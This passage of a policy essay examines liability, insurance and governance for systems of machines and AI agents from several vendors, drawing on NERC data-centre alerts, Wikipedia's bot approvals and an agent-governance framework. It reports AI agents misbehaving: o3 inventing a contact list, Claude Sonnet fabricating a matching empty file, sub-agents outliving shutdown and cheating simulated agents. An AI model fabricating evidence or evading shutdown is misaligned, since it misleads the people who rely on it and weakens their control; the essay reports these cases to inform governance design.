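Suppose door 1 were a medical device, and its plan allowed the vendor to improve how it recognised trolleys as long as the door always shut within ten seconds. The new version would have failed that test, and the vendor would have had to drop it or apply again. But the plan would contain the ten-second limit only if somebody had told the vendor about the lock. Each plan also covers only one maker's device, so two vendors could each stay within an approved plan and still produce a combination nobody had examined.

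The way a medical device was approved can also affect liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many injury claims under state law. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, which usually doesn't block such claims.

### Proposals for dividing the cost

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an additional law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by late October lawmakers were divided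 over whether to revive such rules.

One option is to make the integrator strictly liable for any interaction failure, even if a court would not find the system defective. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. Here that is often the integrator, because it chooses the machines, can demand contracts from their vendors and can test the machines together. Under this rule, an injured person would also know whom to sue.

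But the integrator doesn't control the updates. Suppose an update to door 1 will cause €100,000 of harm on average, and the vendor could prevent it with a joint test that costs €40,000. If the integrator has to pay for all the harm, the vendor saves €40,000 by skipping the test. A large hospital group could insist on the test when it buys the doors, but a small clinic probably couldn't, and it might not learn of the update until after the accident.

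Sharing liability among the vendors would give each of them some reason to care about the others' products, and the court would not have to find a single culprit. But equal shares weaken everyone's incentives. If four companies split the €100,000, door 1's vendor saves only €25,000 by preventing the harm, so it still won't spend €40,000 on the test. The economist Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) describes the general problem that no way of dividing a joint result among a group's members gives every member the full benefit of its own effort.

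Charging each company the full €100,000 would restore the incentive, but it would collect €400,000 for €100,000 of harm and might drive careful vendors out of the market. Shares based on each company's contribution would be fairer, but to work them out a court would need the same missing records as for a claim based on fault.

Compulsory insurance would pay the injured person first and leave the insurers to settle who bears the loss. European countries already require it for motor vehicles. The Product Liability Directive doesn't require insurance, but it lets countries use compensation schemes when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. Insurers could also enforce some standards, for instance by refusing to cover a robot that doesn't keep a log.

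Insurers would struggle to set a price, though, partly because interaction failures are rare and poorly recorded, and partly because one update can affect every site at once. If 1,000 airlocks each have an independent 1% chance of an accident in a year, an insurer can expect about 10 claims and will usually see between 4 and 16. If instead a shared update causes accidents at all 1,000 in one year out of 100, the average is still 10 claims a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and 1,000 claims in the bad one. The simultaneous disconnections in Virginia suggest that the second pattern is a realistic risk.

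For a building, strict liability for the integrator is probably the best of these options, provided the integrator can recover the cost from a vendor that changed its product without notice. That would give door 1's vendor a reason to announce its updates, which costs far less than a joint test. A public street has no integrator, so someone hurt in an accident involving a taxi and a delivery robot would do better with compulsory insurance for both machines. Either insurer would have to pay in full at once and could recover a share from the other later.

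## What would governing a multi-vendor system require?

Liability and insurance settle who pays after an accident, but someone must also decide beforehand which machines may operate in the same place, who must be told when one of them changes, and who may switch them off. Within a single company, managers can make all of these decisions, but when machines from several companies operate together, each company can decide only for its own machines.

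### Three degrees of common authority

In their August 2026 framework for AI agents, Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. The company whose five agents overpaid an unhappy customer is in this position.
- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The agreement covers what terms mean, who is liable and how to settle disputes, and shared message formats, identities and logs put it into practice.
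- In open environments, agents meet strangers on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. Some may follow common standards voluntarily, but nobody can make the rest do so.

The framework covers only agents built on language models, but it fits other machines fairly well. For example, the competing drone operators around Dallas have federated governance. The crosswalk in West Hollywood was close to an open environment, though traffic law and the city's terms for the robots applied there.

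A company loses more of its controls with each step from singular governance to open environments. For example, one agent may use "approved" for a manager's opinion, while another may read it as a committee's decision. A company that runs both agents can define the word and have software reject any other use. If two companies run the agents, they must first agree on the definition, and each then depends on the other to apply it. A company whose agent encounters an unfamiliar agent can only instruct its own agent not to rely on the word.

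Reid and colleagues follow four practices through the three tiers.

| Practice | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: whose agent caused the outcome | It can log every agent itself | Each log stops at a company's boundary, so they need shared identities and a trusted log | An agent may have no verifiable identity, and can return under a new one |
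| Authorisation: whether a principal allowed the action | It can recheck permission before each action | Another company may already have acted on an unauthorised deal | Nobody can force an agent's stray copies to shut down |
| Oversight: whether people can follow and intervene | People can see everything but may not keep up | Nobody sees the overall pattern unless companies pool data | Agents' messages may drift into forms people can't read |
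| Evaluation: whether the system is fit for use | It can test all the agents together | Only a joint test includes the real agents | The other agents are unknown, and tests go out of date |

They illustrate the authorisation problem with a company whose agent is buying servers:

1. The company authorises the agent to spend up to $20,000.
2. The negotiation takes several days. Meanwhile a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system.
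3. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000.
4. The seller's agent accepts, and the sale is binding.

If both agents worked for one company, a manager could cancel the order. Here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would help, but only the marketplace can provide one.

Reid and colleagues say that an organisation chooses its tier, but warn that it can leave singular governance without noticing. If a customer sends their own agent to a company's help desk, for example, the company is now dealing with an agent it doesn't control.

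The framework draws on published research and conversations with companies, and it doesn't measure how well any control works. Reid and colleagues offer its material on open environments as an exploration of what could happen, depending on the standards people adopt today, rather than as a forecast. The framework is most useful for identifying who could act.

### How Wikipedia governs its bots

Wikipedia has governed programs from many independent authors for about two decades. Under English Wikipedia's bot policy, approval works roughly as follows:

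1. The operator files a public request that describes the task, the pages it affects and how often the bot will edit.
2. Other editors comment, and the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers, usually allows a short trial.
3. If the trial goes well, the group approves that task. Small fixes need no new request, but a new task usually does.
4. The bot edits from its own account, which names its operator. The operator has to answer complaints and repair any damage.
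5. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approval.

This procedure did not prevent the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot, which lasted two and a half years. Each bot's task made sense by itself, and the procedure does not require comparing it with every other bot's task. The system did make the conflict easy to repair, because every edit was in one public history and somebody could find the responsible developer and ask for a change.

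These results may not carry over to other systems. Wikipedia can undo almost any edit, its bots involve few trade secrets, and blocking a bot at worst leaves some pages unfinished, whereas blocking a delivery robot could leave it standing in the road.

### The NERC alert of May 2026

Data centres are a harder case, because the companies are commercial and nobody can undo a power cut. On 4 May 2026 NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, issued NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a Level 3 alert, its highest level. An earlier alert had asked grid companies how they dealt with large computing loads, and the replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures. The new one lists seven "Essential Actions":

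1. Planners should collect data from data centres, including the settings of their backup power and when they reconnect.
2. Planners should study how much computing load a fault could remove at once.
3. Planners should review their studies when a data centre grows, changes its settings or takes on a very different use.
4. Line owners should test new sites, where possible at full load, at no load, and with voltage 10% above and below normal.
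5. Planners and line owners should correct weaknesses on the grid's side and help data centres to stay connected during faults.
6. Line owners should install fault recorders at data centres, or get access to existing ones, and share the data.
7. Grid operators should set up communication with data centres and give them instructions to prevent emergencies.

NERC's alert required recipients to acknowledge it by 11 May and to report on their progress by 3 August. Despite its title, "Essential Actions", it did not require them to carry out the actions, and it set no penalty for ignoring them. In the accompanying questionnaire, a company can even answer that it has no plans to change, or plans to do so "Beyond 2028". The alert went only to grid companies, so data centres did not have to do anything.

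The big disconnection in Virginia on 22 July came 11 weeks after the alert and 12 days before the reporting deadline. It confirms the danger behind the alert, which NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes as load reductions and oscillations that take seconds and leave little or no time to respond. It doesn't show that the alert failed, because the recipients still had time to act on it and the public findings don't say which actions Dominion, the local utility, had completed. It also doesn't show that the seven actions would have prevented the event.

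On 16 July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by 31 December (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The drafts, which would put duties on data centres themselves, passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). In November NERC and the grid operator PJM sent FERC separate proposals (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

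The most important rule will specify which disturbances a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM says NERC's initial standards will not include this requirement and expects it in 2027. Henry reports that a NERC working group has suggested starting from a rule that Texas recently adopted.

### An owner for the rule and a register of machines

A joint rule needs an owner to write it down, check proposed changes against it and take responsibility for it. Without an owner, the vendors of two airlock doors can each assume the other is handling the problem. In a building, the integrator can take this role, and EU machinery law already gives it to whoever assembles several machines into one system.

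In Northern Virginia, nobody owned a joint rule for data centres. Shalin Savalia wrote in POWER Magazine that thousands of near-identical devices with no staggering between them "would not survive a design review", but nobody had reviewed the region as one design. On 16 November PJM (2026) asked FERC for rules meant to keep data centres connected during disturbances. If FERC agrees, the region will have a joint rule and an owner for it. The burden of owning a rule is mostly legal. A party that takes one on and fails to enforce it is an obvious target for a lawsuit, so companies that could take the role have a reason to avoid it.

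The owner also needs a register of the machines present, their operators and the versions they run. A regulator can hardly give duties to parties it hasn't listed. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), an earlier Level 3 alert about solar, wind and battery plants, went directly to the plants' registered owners. The 2026 alert could reach data centres only through grid companies, because data centres were not on NERC's register.

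NERC's draft rules would add them, but coverage depends on the size threshold. The alert mentions a plan to register sites of 20 MW or more. By August, Wharton described a threshold of 50 MW for sites connected at 100 kilovolts or more, and *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) gives the same figures for the October version. The roughly 60 load points that disappeared in July 2024 averaged 25 MW. Many of these load points may still qualify, because a site with several connections counts as one, but a fleet of 40 MW sites could cause a gigawatt event without appearing on the register.

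The gap is much wider for AI agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. They note that the technical standards for agent identities are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the identities. Let's Encrypt, a free, automated issuer, solved the equivalent problem for websites. For self-modifying agents, the register could replace the version number with the limits on how each agent may change.

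Registration costs the operators paperwork and some privacy. It also gives attackers a useful list, so not all of it should be public.

### Shared definitions and notice of changes

Shared definitions prevent failures like the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, and they also determine which events count as failures. In the fifth action of its alert, NERC asks planners to ensure that a fault the grid clears normally causes no loss of firm load, which is demand that power suppliers have undertaken to serve. NERC excludes reductions that customers initiate. In Virginia the customers' own equipment disconnected them, so a planner could meet this target even if thousands of megawatts of demand disconnected in the same way. Although its firmest target excludes such reductions, the alert covers them in the studies and in its advice on helping data centres stay connected.

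Industry bodies are usually best placed to write definitions, since they know how people use the terms. The main drawback is the time it takes. Reid and colleagues warn that two companies can still mean different things when they fill in a field called "deadline" or "authorised".

Advance notice of changes would have helped with the airlock whose new door waited for slow trolleys. If the vendor had announced that the door might now stay open for more than ten seconds, the integrator could have changed the lock's time limit first. NERC's third action meets the same need by making a change in a data centre's settings a reason to repeat the grid studies. An integrator can require notice in a purchase contract, and a platform can make it a condition of access.

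Requiring notice of every release could give the integrator more than it can review. Suppose five vendors each release monthly and give 14 days' notice. The integrator receives 60 notices a year, and on average 60 × 14 / 365 = 2.3 releases are waiting for review at any time. That is manageable, but if one vendor released every five hours, about 70 would be waiting. It makes more sense to require notice only when a release could exceed a limit in the machine's contract, much as the FDA lets makers of medical devices release changes that stay within an approved plan. Security repairs need an exception, because announcing a repair two weeks early would also reveal the vulnerability before it is fixed.

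### The power to require joint tests

Vendors have good reasons to avoid joint tests, which cost money and may reveal faults they then have to repair. In the Best Paths project, two of the three vendors withdrew before the stage that needed their control hardware. A multi-vendor system therefore needs someone who can refuse a product if its vendor won't take part in the tests.

That power is strongest before a machine starts work. A utility can decline to connect a data centre until it passes its tests, but would find it much harder to disconnect one already serving customers. PJM's David Souder likewise said the new requirements had to be in place before the load arrives.

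The power is of little use if the test is wrong. The alert's voltage test changes the voltage by at least 10%. The dips of July 2024 were far deeper, and most of the load stayed disconnected because many sites were counting the dips. A single 10% change would probably not have triggered the backup supplies, let alone the counters. The settings that NERC's first action asks planners to collect would be a better guide, if someone compared them with the timing of the breakers.

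Testing also costs small vendors more per installation than large ones. If every release needs a joint test that costs €40,000, a vendor with 1,000 installations pays €40 for each and a vendor with ten pays €4,000. A shared test site whose fees rise with sales would keep the rule from driving small companies out of the market.

### A joint log and someone to read it

A joint log lets an investigator reconstruct a failure that can't be reconstructed from any one company's records. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, one data centre fed current back into the fault in July 2026. The findings don't include a reason, and investigators may need the site's own records to find one. The fault recorders in NERC's sixth action would supply part of a joint log.

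Finance has the most ambitious example. After the crash of 6 May 2010, US regulators ordered exchanges and brokers to send a record of every order to a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of standard time, so the database can't show which of two brokers acted first if their actions were less than 100 milliseconds apart. The database took years to build and by the mid-2020s cost about $200 million a year to run. A log for an airlock would need only a few bytes for each passage.

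Trade secrets are the usual objection, and a serious one. A log can often leave out the sensitive part, as the airlock's log does. When it can't, a regulator or a neutral body can hold the data and publish only general findings. NERC promises to protect confidential information in the replies to its alert and to send FERC an anonymised report. But NERC's study of the 2024 event doesn't name the makers of the backup systems, so a buyer can't use it to choose a better system.

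Governing a multi-vendor system also requires deciding who should hold the log. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested this in a simulated town whose agents could steal, hit each other and set fires. Deliberate crimes are not interaction failures, but the same log would serve for accidents. In one study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town's central computer. There were no crimes when that organisation was honest. When it cheated, the computer allowed 71 crimes by the organisation's own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of the organisation's false reports against innocent agents. The researchers then replaced the central computer with a signed record that every organisation checked for itself. In ten runs with the same kinds of cheating, there were no crimes and no false convictions.

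Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested their own system, used only one company's models, and gave the agents no way to attack the record. The result is still believable because it follows largely from the design. They also found that signing every action did not change the crime rate, which fell to zero only when software used the record to refuse forbidden actions. A shared record could probably enforce a cap on payments in this way, but it could not show whether a correctly signed message is misleading. Reid and colleagues caution that a signature proves only that a company stands by its record, not that the action took place.

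### Authority to stop everything

When machines drive each other in a harmful direction, stopping one of them may not be enough, so somebody needs to be able to stop the whole group. Stock exchanges have this power, and US trading normally halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Wikipedia's administrators can stop bots one account at a time.

Machines may react to a stop command, as to any other input, in ways nobody has tested. An order that made 60 data centres of 50 MW each leave the grid at once would remove 3,000 MW of demand, which is almost exactly what happened at the start of the July 2026 event. If the sites left one at a time, 30 seconds apart, it would take half an hour, but the grid would never lose more than 50 MW in one step. The right speed depends on the whole system, because a stop can be too slow to help or fast enough to do harm.

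The airlock has a similar problem. If the stop command freezes both doors, it may trap someone inside. If it opens both so that people can leave, it breaks the rule. Opening both is probably right in a fire, but someone has to make that choice in advance, and both vendors have to build it in. With AI agents, the command may not reach every machine. An agent can start other agents to do part of its work, and Reid and colleagues warn that these may keep running after the first one stops. They recommend passing the shutdown command on to every such agent and setting a time limit in case the command doesn't arrive.

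Another suggestion is to keep the conditions for an automatic stop secret, so that agents can't learn to stay just short of triggering it. This makes sense against agents that exploit the rules, but it makes the stop harder for everyone else to anticipate. Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, and I think that is the better choice where the main concern is accidents.

Any plan that lets a vendor, an integrator and a regulator all stop the same machines needs an order of priority among them, because conflicting instructions can be dangerous. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one aircraft's automatic warning system told its crew to climb, while an air traffic controller who didn't know this told them to descend. The crew descended, and so did the other aircraft, following its own warning system. The collision killed 71 people. International rules now state clearly that pilots must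 follow the warning system.

Reid and colleagues found that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried. A company that interrupts thousands of businesses over a false alarm could face thousands of claims, so it may hesitate to intervene in a real failure.

### Independent investigation

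Investigation can't prevent the first accident, but it prevents a second. In Virginia, PJM and Dominion are reviewing the July event themselves because they know the equipment best. However, PJM had already called the data centres too sensitive, and Dominion chose the reclosing settings for its own lines, so neither is likely to be the harshest judge of its own part. An outside body is in a better position to conclude that two companies' designs don't fit together.

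Transport has had independent accident investigators for decades. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records from any company involved. It draws on the manufacturers' expertise but writes the conclusions itself. US law keeps its reports out of damages claims, which makes companies less afraid to cooperate. The board can recommend changes but not order them. Its budget is roughly $140 million a year.

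Such a body could not investigate every collision at 4 miles per hour. Confidential reports would take less work for minor events, and aviation also has a scheme for those. AI has little comparable. Reid and colleagues note that the public incident databases mostly contain harms already reported in the news, while companies discover subtler failures internally and do not disclose them.

### Who should be in charge?

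Four kinds of authority could impose these requirements.

| Authority | Whom it can bind | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Vendors that want its business | Knows the site and can test it | A small buyer has little leverage, and a street has no integrator |
| Platform | Everyone who uses it | Can act at once | May favour its own products, and its power ends at its edge |
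| Regulator | Everyone the law covers | Can bind companies that refuse to cooperate | Slow, and often exempts existing machines |
| Voluntary agreement | Its members | Draws on the vendors' own knowledge | The most troublesome company may stay out |

A platform's ability to act quickly is valuable. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, an experiment in which agents from several companies shared files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The operator banned o3 after months of similar inventions. Only the operator could have done this, but the ban came long after the damage. Giving one company this much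 power also has risks, as the cheating host in the simulated town shows. A platform that sells its own agents has a motive to cheat. Open records and a right of appeal would reduce the danger.

Regulators can take years to respond. The first large disconnection of data centres in Virginia was in July 2024, and a binding rule on which disturbances they must tolerate is due in 2027 at the earliest. New rules also tend to exempt existing sites. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that MISO, another US grid operator, decided to apply its full standards only to new data centres, which would exempt up to 30 gigawatts of existing ones. The group calls the risk potentially 20 times that of a 1.5-gigawatt event in Virginia. That figure assumes every exempt site disconnects at once, so it is an upper limit.

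Voluntary agreements are quicker to start, but their record on the grid is not encouraging. PJM and its members adopted voluntary guidelines in 2019 to stop solar and wind plants from disconnecting during minor faults. In 2025 NERC still considered a Level 3 alert necessary, after major events since 2016 had unexpectedly removed more than 15,000 MW of generation. This is only weak evidence against the guidelines, because NERC's total doesn't separate the years before and after 2019, or PJM's area from others. Competition is a more basic problem, because a company that limits its own agents' use of a shared resource may leave more for its rivals.

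Competition law also limits what companies can agree among themselves. A agreed maximum price would have stopped two competing booksellers' programs from raising the price of a book about flies to $23.7 million, but the US Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982) that competitors may not fix even maximum prices. Amazon could probably have set a limit for both sellers. Companies can usually share safety information that has nothing to do with prices or customers, but the legal risk is lower if a standards body or regulator collects it.

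Who should own the joint rule therefore depends on where the machines operate. In a building, it should be the integrator. In an online marketplace, it can be the platform, preferably with a log that participants can check. Streets and power grids need a regulator, because the machines there affect people who never consented. Voluntary groups are most useful for writing definitions and tests that an integrator, platform or regulator then makes compulsory.

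The latest US commitments do little to fill the gap. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. As reported, these duties apply to each company separately, and none requires two companies to test their systems together, combine their logs or warn each other of changes. The January standards could still require auditors to ask how a company's agents behave with other companies' agents. If they don't, all six companies could pass their audits without anyone examining how their agents interact.
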